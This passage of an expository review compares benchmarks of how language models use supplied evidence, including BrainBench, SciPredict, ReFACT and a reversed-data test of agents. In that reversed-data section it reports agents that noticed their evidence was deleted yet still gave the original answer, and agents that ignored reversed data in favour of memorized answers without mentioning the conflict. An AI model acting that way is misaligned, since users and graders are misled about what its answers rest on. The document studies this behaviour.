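Ho and colleagues tested eleven models on single versions of the evidence. As in the competition, they also counted the pairs in which a model judged both versions correctly. Random guessing would get 25 percent of pairs right. The table gives the test results for the strongest model and two of the open models, and human results on a smaller sample.

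| | Tables: macro-F1 | Tables: pairs correct | Figures: macro-F1 | Figures: pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.9 | Not reported | 89.6 | Not reported |
| o4-mini | 81.7 | 65.6 | 75.4 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 74.6 | 52.0 | 66.3 | 38.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 72.0 | 48.4 | 62.3 | 32.8 |

All three models did worse on figures than on tables, while people did about equally well on both. Unpaired claims were more common among the figures and unusually hard for the models, but removing them hardly changed the results. The human scores come from only 45 tables and 35 figures, with two people judging each set, so they could easily be off by 10 points. The 6-point gap between people and o4-mini on tables may therefore be due to chance, but the 14-point gap on figures is probably real.

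Newer systems have closed most of that gap. Ho and colleagues report that the best system in the competition that judged each version separately reached a macro-F1 of 86.5 on tables and figures together. It labeled both versions correctly in 73.8 percent of pairs, and people might not do much better. A person who is right on 88 percent of single versions, and whose mistakes are independent, would get about 77 percent of pairs right (0.88 × 0.88).

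Counting pairs is most useful for weak models. LLaVA-Mistral-7B had a macro-F1 of 48.4, similar to random guessing, but it labeled both versions correctly in only 1.8 percent of pairs, far fewer than a random guesser would. It must have given nearly every claim the same verdict whichever version of the evidence it saw.

In SciClaimEval, the altered table or figure is always the one that fails to support the claim, so a model could do well by noticing signs of tampering, such as a total that no longer matches its column. Testing a model on the tables and figures without the claims would show how much this matters. VitaminC guards against this problem by using altered sentences that support one claim and refute another. SciClaimEval could do the same by adding a second claim to each pair, written to fit the altered version.

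### Recording a model's belief first

A model that keeps its verdict after a reversal may be relying on what it already believed. To record those prior beliefs, Sun and colleagues, whose experiment on contradictory evidence came up earlier, first asked each model about a claim ten times without evidence. If all ten answers agreed, they counted the model as confident, and otherwise as unsure. The verdict could also be right or wrong, which gives four kinds of prior belief.

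They then challenged wrong verdicts with accurate evidence and right verdicts with fabricated evidence. GPT-4o produced the fabricated evidence by replacing key names in the accurate text or reversing its meaning. The table shows how often each kind of verdict changed. Ideally, a model would score 0 in the first two columns and 100 in the last two, while a model that always followed the evidence it was given would score 100 in all four.

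| Model | Right and confident | Right but unsure | Wrong but confident | Wrong and unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 28.3 | 56.0 | 40.8 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.7 | 51.5 | 43.7 | 60.0 |
| Phi-4 | 50.6 | 51.2 | 42.8 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.4 | 39.2 | 29.8 | 47.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 28.4 | 44.2 | 26.4 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8 | 74.7 | 24.7 | 57.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 70.1 | 67.0 | 30.8 | 40.2 |

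The models gave up wrong beliefs more often when they were unsure, though the difference was tiny for Mistral-7B. Five of the seven models also gave up right beliefs more often when unsure. But the unsure groups are often small. For example, only 1.4 percent of Qwen3-32B's verdicts were both wrong and unsure.

The strangest result came from Llama3-8B, which changed 70 percent of its confident right verdicts when shown fabricated evidence but only 31 percent of its confident wrong ones when shown accurate evidence. It seems unlikely that the fabricated evidence was more persuasive simply because it was false. GPT-4o, which wrote it, may have stated the opposite conclusion more plainly than the real sources did. The accurate and fabricated texts also concerned different claims, since each model saw only evidence against its own verdict. Showing both kinds of evidence for every claim would separate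 the effect of the evidence from that of the claim.

Two further results suggest that a model's response to evidence depends heavily on the claims and texts used. When the claims described news events that took place after the model's training, Llama3-8B accepted accurate evidence against its confident verdicts 95 percent of the time. All those claims were true, so a tendency to answer "supported" would also have raised this figure. On 3,000 health claims, accurate evidence corrected 74 percent of its confident errors. The overall margin between good and bad evidence was −0.007 on health claims, compared with −0.661 on news and political claims. The two sets of results differ widely for this model, although Sun and colleagues consider them highly consistent. The ranking of models on political claims may therefore not hold for scientific ones.

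Most of the models resisted fabricated evidence better when it changed only the names than when it changed the whole meaning. Sun and colleagues conclude that reversed meanings are harder to resist. But evidence about a different person or place often doesn't contradict the claim, just as an abstract about rapamycin doesn't refute a claim about tacrolimus. Even a model that relies only on the text may then be right to keep its verdict.

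### Reversing the data behind an answer

Researchers now also give AI agents raw data to analyze. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested whether the agents' conclusions came from those data. It used 18 questions from BAISBench, a test in which agents analyze measurements of gene activity in single cells. For example, an agent might have to find out which type of cell a gene is most active in.

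For each question, they chose in advance a statistic that settles the answer, such as the cell type with the highest average activity. They then made three kinds of altered data files:

- **Preserved:** the cells and genes are in a new order and the samples have new names, but the statistic gives the same answer.
- **Withdrawn:** the evidence is gone, for instance because the researchers deleted the gene in question.
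- **Reversed:** the statistic now gives a different answer, for instance because the researchers moved a gene's activity to another cell type.

The researchers recalculated the statistic on every file to confirm that the edit had worked. They also rewrote all the files the same way, because an agent in an early trial had detected a swap by finding an old file name stored inside a compressed file.

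Zhang and Li defined evidence-grounded accuracy to measure whether answers depended on the data. An agent gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly on the original data, switches to the new answer when the data are reversed, and either changes its answer or states that the data can't support one when evidence is withdrawn.

| Model | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
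|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94 | 80 | 63 | 35 |

The three Claude models averaged 95 percent accuracy with the data and 83 percent with only the question and some background. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41 percent. Random variation between runs explains little of the drop, because the answers stayed the same on 98 percent of the preserved files.

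Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest ordinary accuracy and the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. It had fewer correct answers to begin with, so those answers may have interfered less with its use of the data. But part of its lead came from changing its answer when evidence was withdrawn, without stating that evidence was missing. With so few models and questions, the reversed ranking could also be due to chance.

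Many agents noticed a withdrawal and answered anyway. In one run, an agent was asked which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. It noted that PECAM1 was missing from the data, then chose it as "the only option left" and got full credit. Across the Claude runs, 35 percent of answers after a withdrawal included a statement that the question couldn't be answered from the data, and 84 percent of those still gave the original answer. The multiple-choice format partly explains this, because an agent could reach the original answer by ruling out the others. Adding an option for insufficient data more than halved the credit that Claude agents got after a withdrawal, without reducing their accuracy on the original data.

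Elimination can't explain why agents ignored reversed data, because those data point to a specific new answer. To test whether stored knowledge was responsible, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with a code in ten of the tasks. Accuracy without data fell from 87 to 27 percent, close to chance, while accuracy with data barely changed. The share of runs that followed reversed data rose from 58 to 93 percent. The agents could evidently do the analysis, but familiar gene names often led them to give a memorized answer instead. The test is much like the one suggested earlier for the rapamycin claim, which would use an invented drug name.

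The graders had the same weakness. Zhang and Li calculated how often runs that followed the reversed data scored higher than runs that didn't. The benchmark's own score, which uses the original answer key, was higher for the run that followed the data in only 11 percent of comparisons, counting ties as half. Two language models that read a summary of each analysis did about the same, at 12 and 10 percent, because they had the same key. When instructed to judge whether the answer followed from the data, both rose above 70 percent.

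### Following the text or judging the truth

Whether a model *should* follow reversed evidence depends on its task. If it is told to judge the claim that rapamycin slows aging only by the edited abstract, in which the drug shortens flies' lives, the right verdict is "refuted". If it is asked whether rapamycin slows aging, it should also consider the many published studies in which flies on the drug lived longer. It might reasonably answer that the claim is probably true and that the abstract needs checking.

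One argument for following the text is that new findings often contradict what people believed. The genuine abstract by Bearden and colleagues also reports shorter lives, at high doses in one strain of fly. A model that rejected the fabricated abstract because it was surprising would probably reject the genuine one too. A reviewer who combines many papers also needs a separate verdict on each, because if the model shifts every verdict toward the accepted view, the combined result will look more certain than the studies justify.

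The argument for distrusting supplied evidence is that most people who ask about a treatment want to know whether it works. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) recall a search engine that in 2024 faithfully repeated a forum joke and advised people to put glue in pizza sauce. Mo and colleagues gave models trial reports that credited objects and poisons with the effects of real treatments. One model explained away a SIM card as a flat, possibly absorbable material, where a doctor would have questioned the report. Mo and colleagues don't argue that models should always question the evidence, and they consider the boundary between faithfulness and safety unclear.

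Pham and Tran argue that no fixed rule can be right everywhere, because the best choice depends on how often the texts are reliable. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a model's own beliefs about claims of this kind are right 90 percent of the time, and its errors are independent of errors in the texts. If 95 percent of the texts are accurate, the odds that the text is right when the two disagree are

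(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 2.1

so the model should follow the text. If only half the texts are accurate, the odds are 0.05/0.45, or about 0.11, and it should keep its belief. The claim, the abstract and the model are the same in both cases. Only the reliability of the collection has changed, and the model can't learn that from a single abstract.

The tests in this section therefore give opposite scores for the same behavior:

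| Test | Model follows the reversed evidence | Model keeps its original answer |
|---|---|---|
| VitaminC and SciClaimEval | Right | Wrong |
| Sun and colleagues, fabricated evidence | Wrong | Right |
| BAISBench with its original key | Wrong | Right |
| Zhang and Li, evidence-grounded accuracy | Right | Wrong |

A score is meaningful only if the test-maker chooses the task and explains it to the model before it answers. Otherwise a low score could mean either that the model read poorly or that it gave a reasonable answer to a different question. Zhang and Li acknowledge that a scientist might distrust data that contradict known biology. But in most of the runs where the model kept the original answer, it never mentioned a conflict, so deliberate distrust probably explains few of them.

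Models can fail to carry out even clear instructions. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 premises that contradict common knowledge, such as "excessive rain makes deserts expand." The models had to combine the premise with what they knew to decide, for instance, whether excessive rain promotes cactus growth. Accuracy was close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, compared with at least 90 percent when the premise agreed with common knowledge. The models sometimes ignored the premise and sometimes followed it blindly.

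A system can also report both the answer a text implies and the model's own answer. Pham and Tran built one that then chooses between them or abstains, based on the user's estimate of how often the texts are right. They tested it on general-knowledge questions, each with accurate and altered versions of the same facts, and scored it by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When the user's estimate was correct, the system beat the best existing method by up to 26 points. The advantage disappeared on questions the model couldn't answer without the text.

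## BrainBench: choosing the real abstract without evidence

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, tested whether models could predict how experiments turn out. Their test, BrainBench, puts a real neuroscience abstract beside a copy in which someone has changed the result, and the test-taker has to pick the real one. The background and methods are the same in both versions, and the test-taker gets no data, full paper or search results. Judging which result sounds more likely is therefore the intended task, unlike in most of the tests described so far.

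BrainBench measures how often a model's predictions match what neuroscientists went on to publish. It can't measure sensitivity to evidence, because it contains no evidence to remove or reverse.

### How to falsify an abstract

The abstracts appeared in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists on the research team altered 200 of them, and GPT-4 produced another 100 altered versions. Each edit had to keep the background and methods unchanged and substantially change the main result with as few words as possible, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or replacing "decreases" with "increases". The abstract also had to stay coherent, so one reversal often required several more later in the text.

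GPT-4 was instructed to write abstracts that were "empirically wrong, but not logically incoherent", and was given examples of edits that fail. If the altered text says that one brain area increases the activity of another, and the next sentence begins "This decrease", anyone can find the original without knowing any neuroscience. An edit also fails if the new result could also be true. For example, a brain imaging study of learning might report activity in the hippocampus and not mention the striatum. The striatum may have been active too, so swapping one for the other doesn't reliably make the abstract false. The claim about tacrolimus had the same fault.

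The instructions also list mistakes from GPT-4's earlier attempts, such as editing the opening sentence, missing one of several places that needed to change, and contradicting the abstract's conclusion. Experts and GPT-4 then checked all 300 items. Eight of GPT-4's versions matched human-made ones word for word.

### The perplexity rule

The models never answered a question. Luo and colleagues gave each model the two versions separately, after a short introduction telling it that it was a neuroscientist, and measured the perplexity of each. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token a probability based on the tokens before it. For an abstract X with t tokens, the perplexity is

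PPL(X) = exp( −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | all tokens before xᵢ) )

Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If a model gave every token a probability of 1/9, the perplexity would be 9. The version of the abstract with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice, so the model is right when PPL(original) < PPL(altered).

An invented four-token result shows the calculation:

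| Token | Probability in the original | Probability in the altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| increased / decreased | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| response | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Product of the four | 0.005 | 0.00125 |
| Perplexity | (1/0.005)^(1/4) ≈ 3.8 | (1/0.00125)^(1/4) ≈ 5.3 |

The original abstract has the lower perplexity, so the model gets this item right. If the real study had found a decrease, the same probabilities would have led to the wrong answer.

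In a full abstract the gap is far smaller, because the two versions share nearly all their tokens. If one token out of 250 is four times less likely, perplexity rises only from 9 to about 9.05. The size of the gap doesn't affect the choice, though Luo and colleagues use it to measure the model's confidence. The text before the first edit has the same probability in both versions, so the outcome depends on the edited words and on how well the later text fits them.

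Averaging over tokens can occasionally make the model "choose" the version to which it assigns a lower probability overall. Suppose the editor's replacement is a longer word that the model splits into one extra token, and that token is almost certain once the word has begun. In the same 250-token abstract, the extra token would lower the perplexity from 9.05 to about 8.97, and the altered version would be selected. Such cases should help the original about as often as they hurt it, so they probably add noise to the scores without inflating them.

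### Scores for models and neuroscientists

Fifteen models averaged 81.4 percent on the expert-made items, where guessing would score 50. The 171 neuroscientists who took the test averaged 63.4 percent. When Luo and colleagues counted only the fifth of answers for which participants rated their own expertise highest, the human average rose to 66.2 percent. Every model beat the human average overall and in each of five subfields. Results were similar on the items made by GPT-4.

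These 2024 results are for open models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which are now several generations old. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones. Versions trained for conversation did about 3 points worse than their base versions, perhaps because that training disturbs the probabilities a model learned from scientific text.

The human volunteers averaged about ten years of experience, but they received abstracts from across the field rather than from their own specialties. The 66.2 percent figure suggests that closer expertise helps only a little, though it relies on volunteers' ratings of their own knowledge.

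Luo and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B further on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, which raised its accuracy by 3 points, or about six of the 200 items. They call the improvement significant, but they tested the change in the perplexity of the real abstracts, not the change in accuracy. The training should also lower the perplexity of the altered abstracts, so a drop on the real ones doesn't show that the model got better at telling them apart.

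An item's difficulty for people was only weakly related to its difficulty for models. The correlation averaged 0.15, compared with 0.75 between two models. Part of this gap comes from noise in the human scores, since each item received only about five human answers. Noise pushes a correlation toward zero, but removing it would raise 0.15 to only about 0.21 if true human accuracy varied between items with a standard deviation of 20 points. Because their errors differ, people and models can correct each other's mistakes. Luo and colleagues cite a later study in which combined human and model judgments on BrainBench were better than either alone.

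The models' confidence was informative too. For every model, and for the neuroscientists, accuracy was higher on items where confidence was higher.

### Had the models seen the abstracts before?

A model that had memorized a real abstract would give it a low perplexity and choose it without predicting anything. Luo and colleagues checked for this in several ways, including comparing a text's perplexity with how well zlib, a file compression program, can shrink it. If a passage compresses badly but has a low perplexity, the model has probably memorized it. The Gettysburg Address, which must appear many times in any large collection of web text, showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not.

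This check can detect a famous speech but may miss a paper that appeared only once in a model's training data. For some of the models, the training data is known, and scientific articles in it had much the same ratios as articles outside it. Luo and colleagues suggest that models retain rarely repeated articles as general patterns rather than exact text. That may be true, but the result also means that an ordinary ratio can't prove an abstract was new to the model.

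They also found that the models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, even though the early ones were more likely to have had a preprint in the training data.

Models don't need to have memorized the abstracts to beat people on this test, although memorization could still have helped some of the larger models. The best evidence comes from models whose training data the researchers controlled completely. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained versions of GPT-2 from scratch on neuroscience papers published between 2002 and 2022, before any of the test abstracts. The smallest, with 124 million parameters, roughly matched the neuroscientists, and the largest, with 774 million, beat them.

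### Learned relationships or typical wording?

Luo and colleagues believe the models have learned patterns that connect neuroscience methods to results. A more modest explanation is that the models detect which sentences are typical of neuroscience papers, and that real findings tend to be typical.

The simplest form of the second explanation is wrong. Scores fell sharply when the researchers showed the models only the sentences that contained edits. If the models were choosing "increases" over "decreases" just because it is the more common word, they wouldn't have needed the rest of the abstract. Scores also fell significantly when the researchers mixed in sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield, so general neuroscience text can't fully replace the details of the study itself.

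But the rest of an abstract contains more than the methods. Scientists write the opening sentences after they know the result, and they usually choose background that leads up to it. An abstract that begins by describing how a brain region supports memory probably reports that damage to the region harms memory. A model could use this connection without understanding the experiment. An editor may also have missed a phrase elsewhere in the abstract that fits only the original result. The test with isolated sentences would remove both kinds of hint along with the information about the methods.

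Luo, Ramscar and Love trained a second set of GPT-2 models on the same papers, with the characters of each text in reverse order. These models had higher perplexities than those trained on normal text but did slightly better on BrainBench, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The experiment compared only three model sizes, so it could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

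A reversed model reaches the conclusion and the results before it reaches the methods. It might seem that such a model can't be predicting results from methods, but probability theory allows both directions:

p × p(result | background) = p(result) × p

Here "background" includes the methods. The left side describes an ordinary model and the right side a reversed one, and both products equal the probability of the whole abstract. A perfect model would therefore rank the two versions the same way in either direction. We would expect good scores on reversed text whether a model has learned how experiments work or only which introductions go with which findings. But the result is evidence against the idea that the models reason from methods to results in the order a scientist would. Luo, Ramscar and Love conclude that language models are general pattern learners, and they warn against treating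 good performance as a sign of humanlike processing.

The difficulty of test items for the reversed models also correlated less with their difficulty for people, at 0.05 compared with 0.13 for the ordinary models. Both correlations are too low to show much about how either kind of model makes its choices.

A better test would change the methods and keep both the original and altered results. Suppose an abstract describes stimulating a brain region and reports that memory improved. Researchers could change "stimulated" to "silenced" throughout the background and methods, then measure again which result has the lower perplexity. A model that has learned how methods relate to results should now often favor the altered result, while one that relies on the typical findings for that region should keep its original choice. This test would resemble VitaminC's contrastive pairs, with the description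 of the experiment in place of the evidence.

### True findings that sound unlikely

The perplexity rule has a limit that better training can't entirely remove. If the real result is less expected than the altered one, the real abstract has the higher perplexity, and the model gets the item wrong because the rule uses no other information. With an average accuracy of 81.4 percent, the real abstract had the higher perplexity in nearly a fifth of cases.

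The abstract by Bearden and colleagues, in which high doses of rapamycin shortened flies' lives, would make a hard item. An editor would change the result so that the flies lived longer. A model trained on the rapamycin literature would probably assign this false version a lower perplexity and choose it, because most earlier studies found that the drug lengthened life. A model that had learned those studies more thoroughly might make the wrong choice with more confidence.

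More knowledge can change a model's predictions, but some experiments contradict even the best prediction available beforehand. If the more likely outcome, given everything known beforehand, were the true one 90 percent of the time, no predictor could average more than 90 percent. A BrainBench score depends on both what the model knows and how predictable neuroscience is, and nobody knows how close 81.4 percent is to the limit.

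*Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (Zhang and Evans, 2025) measured perplexity for more than two million papers published after the models were trained. The table gives averages for Llama-3-8B, one of the models, on abstracts from the natural and social sciences.

| Group of papers | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nominated as surprising by a panel of scientists | 13.20 |
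| Nominated as unsurprising by the same panel | 9.14 |
| Linked to *Nature*'s ten people who shaped science in 2024 | 12.25 |
| *Chemical & Engineering News*' fascinating findings of 2024 | 12.19 |
| *Physics World*'s top ten breakthroughs of 2024 | 11.02 |
| Retracted research articles | 12.09 |
| Research articles in general | 9.15 |

The celebrated papers and the retracted ones have nearly the same perplexity, and both are well above the average. A high score alone therefore doesn't distinguish a discovery from a paper that the journal later retracted. Similarly, Zhang and Evans found that papers with high perplexity were unusually common in both the most and the least prestigious journals.

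These comparisons are between different papers, often from different fields, so some of the gaps in perplexity may come from unusual vocabulary. Zhang and Evans tested for this by gradually replacing words in abstracts with synonyms. Perplexity changed by less than half a standard deviation, and they conclude that it mainly reflects meaning. That seems reasonable for comparing whole papers, but half a standard deviation is probably much larger than the gap between the two versions of a BrainBench abstract, which may differ by only a few words. An editor's choice between two synonyms could therefore sometimes determine which version a model picks.

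Zhang and Evans's results don't settle which explanation of BrainBench is right, because even a model that understood experiments perfectly would assign high perplexity to surprising discoveries. The results do show that using perplexity to screen for false findings would flag many important discoveries and miss a fabricated result carefully made to look ordinary.

Luo and colleagues also warn that scientists might abandon a study because a model predicts a different outcome. That would sometimes save time, but the model's prediction might instead rest on gaps or errors in the literature, and the abandoned study could have led to a breakthrough. They add that a result the model predicted with high confidence might be only a small advance.

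### SciPredict: the same question in a harder form

Models look much less able to predict experimental results on a newer test, *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026). Its 405 tasks come from physics, biology and chemistry papers published after March 2025. Each task is to predict the outcome of an experiment from a description of the experiment and what the scientists measured. The 15 models scored between 14 and 26 percent, and experts answering questions in or near their own subfields scored about 20 percent.

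| Type of question | Share of tasks | Gemini 3 Pro | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 40% | 36.2 | 26.5 |
| Written answer | 32% | 22.4 | 22.1 |
| Number | 28% | 12.8 | 8.9 |
| All tasks | 100% | 25.3 | 20.2 |

The models' confidence ratings also didn't indicate which predictions were correct. Accuracy stayed near 20 percent at every rating from 1 to 5. Qwen3-235B's ratings averaged 4.7, but it was right on only 16.6 percent of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a lower average rating, 3.3, and was right on 23 percent.

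The experts were far better at judging their own predictions. Sehwag and colleagues asked them how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. Their accuracy rose from about 5 percent on tasks they considered impossible to about 80 percent on those they considered very feasible. Their confidence ratings also tracked accuracy. Since the experts got only 82 of the 405 tasks right, they can have considered at most about a quarter of the tasks very feasible.

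Models did better on the tasks that experts had rated as feasible. Some outcomes are evidently easier for everyone to predict, and experts can recognize them, but the models' own ratings don't distinguish them from the rest.

An expert can give a high feasibility rating after recalling a similar result rather than working out the answer from theory. One question asked for a measure of how much the number of protons varies in collisions between gold nuclei. The expert recalled that an earlier run of the same detector had found about 0.4, answered 0.4, and rated the task very feasible. The accepted range was 0.25 to 0.40. Knowing about a similar measurement helps experts judge their own predictions, but it is different from understanding what the new experiment will do.

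### Why the two tests disagree

Much of the difference between 81 and 20 percent could come from the format. BrainBench has two options, so guessing scores 50 percent. SciPredict's multiple-choice questions have three or four, so guessing should score between 25 and 33 percent, and the experts did no better than chance on them. The format doesn't explain the whole difference, though. BrainBench's models covered 63 percent of the distance between guessing and a perfect score, while Gemini 3 Pro covered at most 15 percent of it on SciPredict's multiple-choice questions.

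A model has to get more things right in a written answer than in a BrainBench choice. One task asks how activating or inhibiting the dopamine supply to two parts of the amygdala affects the way mice unlearn a fear. The scoring guide lists seven points, including that inhibition in one part makes no reliable difference. If a model got each point right 81.4 percent of the time, as often as the models chose correctly on BrainBench, and its errors were independent, it would get all seven right about 24 percent of the time (0.814⁷), close to the actual scores. With partial credit, Gemini 3 Pro's score rises from 22.4 to 37.7 percent.

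Numerical answers are graded even more strictly. In one task, the model must predict how many decibels the output of a light-controlling device drifts in 16 minutes, and only answers from 7.2 to 8.8 count. A model could correctly predict a large drift and still get no credit.

The two tests also supply different information. Both versions of a BrainBench abstract include a result and a conclusion, so the model only has to judge which version fits better. In SciPredict, an expert describes the setup and leaves out the outcome. The model has to produce the outcome itself or choose between options that reviewers had checked for scientific plausibility. When Sehwag and colleagues removed the options from the multiple-choice questions and asked for written answers about the same experiments, accuracy dropped for nearly all the models.

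Confidence also means something different in each test. BrainBench calculates it from the gap between two perplexities, while in SciPredict the model states a number. A model's probabilities may contain useful information about its uncertainty that doesn't appear in its written answer. Luo and colleagues argue that prompting in general gives less reliable judgments than probabilities. Sehwag and colleagues chose stated ratings partly because commercial services typically don't provide the probabilities, and because token probabilities don't always capture uncertainty about a whole claim.

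The subject matter may also be a cause. BrainBench covers one field, where many results have a direction that an editor can reverse. SciPredict covers 33 subfields, and the experts' accuracy fell to 8.8 percent in chemistry.

Researchers could separate these causes by giving both kinds of test to the same open models. They could measure the perplexity of each SciPredict option after the experiment's description and see whether accuracy and calibration improve. They could also ask the models to write out the results of BrainBench studies without seeing either version of the abstract. If changing the format changed scores on the same experiments by as much as the published scores differ, the format would be the main cause.

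The strongest models SciPredict tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025, so its scores don't show how well the best models of late 2026 predict experimental results.

### Wastewater abstracts from 2026

Calculating perplexity requires access to a model's probabilities, so testers usually can't run BrainBench in its original form on the strongest commercial models. They would have to show the model both versions of an abstract and ask which is real, and that is a different task. The original test still works on newer open models, and *Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a field far from neuroscience.

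The researchers collected 100 abstracts published between March and June 2026, had the model GLM-5.1 change the results, and corrected the changes by hand. Sixteen abstracts were too difficult to alter without making the false version obvious, which left 84 for the test. Thirty specialists scored about 77 percent, and a small version of Gemma 4 scored about 81 percent. The 8-billion-parameter Ministral-3 and BioWater, a version of it that the researchers had fine-tuned on wastewater research, scored between 88 and 92 percent.

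With 84 items, Gemma 4's four-point lead over the specialists could easily be chance, and a range of 88 to 92 percent amounts to only three or four items. The larger gap between the specialists and the two best models is more convincing. These specialists scored higher than the neuroscientists had, perhaps because they worked in a narrower field and could replace any abstract they didn't fully understand, whereas the models had to judge all 84.

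Xu and colleagues call this ability "comprehension fidelity" and conclude that the small models understand the science better than the experts do. The name is misleading, because a model can choose the more expected result without understanding how the study reached it. Perplexity gaps were also larger when the models were right than when they were wrong, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign of knowledge. This difference shows that the models weren't choosing at random, but a model that had learned only typical wording could produce the same pattern.

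The team left three of its seven models out of this part of the study. The largest, with 397 billion parameters, needed too much memory. The other two, Granite 4.1 and a small version of Qwen3.5, gave unusually high perplexities, which may point to a fault in the calculation. But high perplexity alone doesn't disqualify a model, since the models trained on reversed text also had higher perplexities and chose just as well. The team could have shown whether anything was wrong with Granite 4.1 and the small Qwen3.5 by reporting how often they chose correctly.

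## ReFACT and SciReview: finding a plausible error in scientific text

A model can pick the real abstract on BrainBench without knowing what is wrong with the altered one. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025), a dataset paper published in March 2026, also asks models to point to the error. Its dataset contains 1,001 questions from r/AskScience, a science forum on Reddit, each with a correct answer and an altered copy of that answer. The models received no abstracts or search results, so they had only their stored knowledge and the wording of the answers.

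### Altering the answers

The researchers used top-rated answers, keeping those where the question and answer together ran to between 500 and 1,000 characters. Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, altered each answer in one of two ways. For a negation, it reversed each factual sentence in turn and kept the most convincing result. For an entity replacement, it picked a technical term and replaced it throughout the answer, for example changing DNA to RNA. A smaller model filtered out replacements that were synonyms of the original term. The dataset has 527 negations and 474 entity replacements.

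The software marked the altered words as it made each change, and three annotators checked the result. A pair stayed in the dataset only if at least two of them found the altered answer coherent, relevant and false, with every change marked. In the final batch of 400, 58 percent passed.

Wang and colleagues describe the dataset as expert-annotated, but pairs of annotators agreed only 72.6 percent of the time. If 58 percent of the items were valid, annotators would agree about 51 percent of the time by chance, so Cohen's kappa would be roughly 0.44, well below the 0.75 for SciFact's labels.

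Some replacements may also be easy to spot without following the explanation around them. The instructions to Gemma give "echo neurons" as an example of a replacement for "mirror neurons", and a system could reject it just because the term is invented.

### A correct verdict with the wrong location

The data page for *ReFACT* (2025) shows an item that asks why there are no saltwater amphibians. The correct answer is that there is one, the crab-eating frog, which can "retain osmotic equilibrium" with salt water. The altered copy has "osmotic disequilibrium" instead. Suppose a model wrongly believes that no amphibian lives in salt water. It would respond to the three main tasks like this:

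| Task | What the model receives | Response | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge one answer | The altered answer | "False" | Right |
| Locate the error | The altered answer, and a notice that it contains an error | "crab-eating frog" | Wrong |
| Choose between two answers | Both answers, in random order | A guess, since both mention the frog | Right half the time |

The model correctly rejects the altered answer, but its reason is a mistake about frogs. It would reject the original answer for the same reason, so it would score 50 percent on the pair. Accidents like this don't raise overall accuracy on ReFACT, because the models also judge the originals, but they do raise the share of altered answers that a model catches, which can look like skill at finding errors.

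Llama 3.3 70B rejected 90 percent of the altered answers, but its accuracy of 67 percent implies that it also rejected about 56 percent of the correct ones. GPT-4o rejected 66 percent of the altered answers and about 32 percent of the correct ones. If GPT-4o also had objections unrelated to the planted error for 32 percent of the altered answers, it recognized the error in only about half of them ((66 − 32)/(100 − 32) = 50 percent).

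The table gives accuracy for all nine models, in percent. Guessing would score 50 on the first two tasks.

| Model | Judge one answer | Choose between two | Locate a negation | Locate a replacement | Restore the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 51 | 53 | 13 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58 | 52 | 36 | 38 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65 | 71 | 44 | 46 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71 | 56 | 61 | 46 | 24 |
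| Llama 3.2 1B | 49 | 50 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52 | 48 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67 | 50 | 69 | 13 | 16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62 | 59 | 59 | 7 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 67 | 60 | 66 | 47 | 28 |

Wang and colleagues found that when models marked the wrong passage as the error, 61 percent of the marked passages were unrelated to the real error. Some of the remaining failures may reflect strict scoring, because a model has to find every instance of the altered term, and the term appears more than once in 16.5 percent of the items.

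A second measure, intersection over union, gives partial credit. It divides the overlap between the two marked passages by all the text that either one covers. Marking only "disequilibrium" in the frog item would earn one half if the overlap is counted in words. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.24 on this measure for replacements, so it found at least part of the error in more than the 13 percent of cases reported above.

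The last column probably understates the models' knowledge. In that task the researchers blanked out the altered term, asked for the original, and accepted only an exact match, so an answer of "osmotic balance" would count as wrong.

The original answers also come from a forum and may contain mistakes, and a model that pointed to one of these would lose the point. The researchers ran every task separately, so the scores don't show how often a model gave the correct verdict but the wrong location. Asking for both in the same reply would show this.

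### Why choosing between two answers was harder

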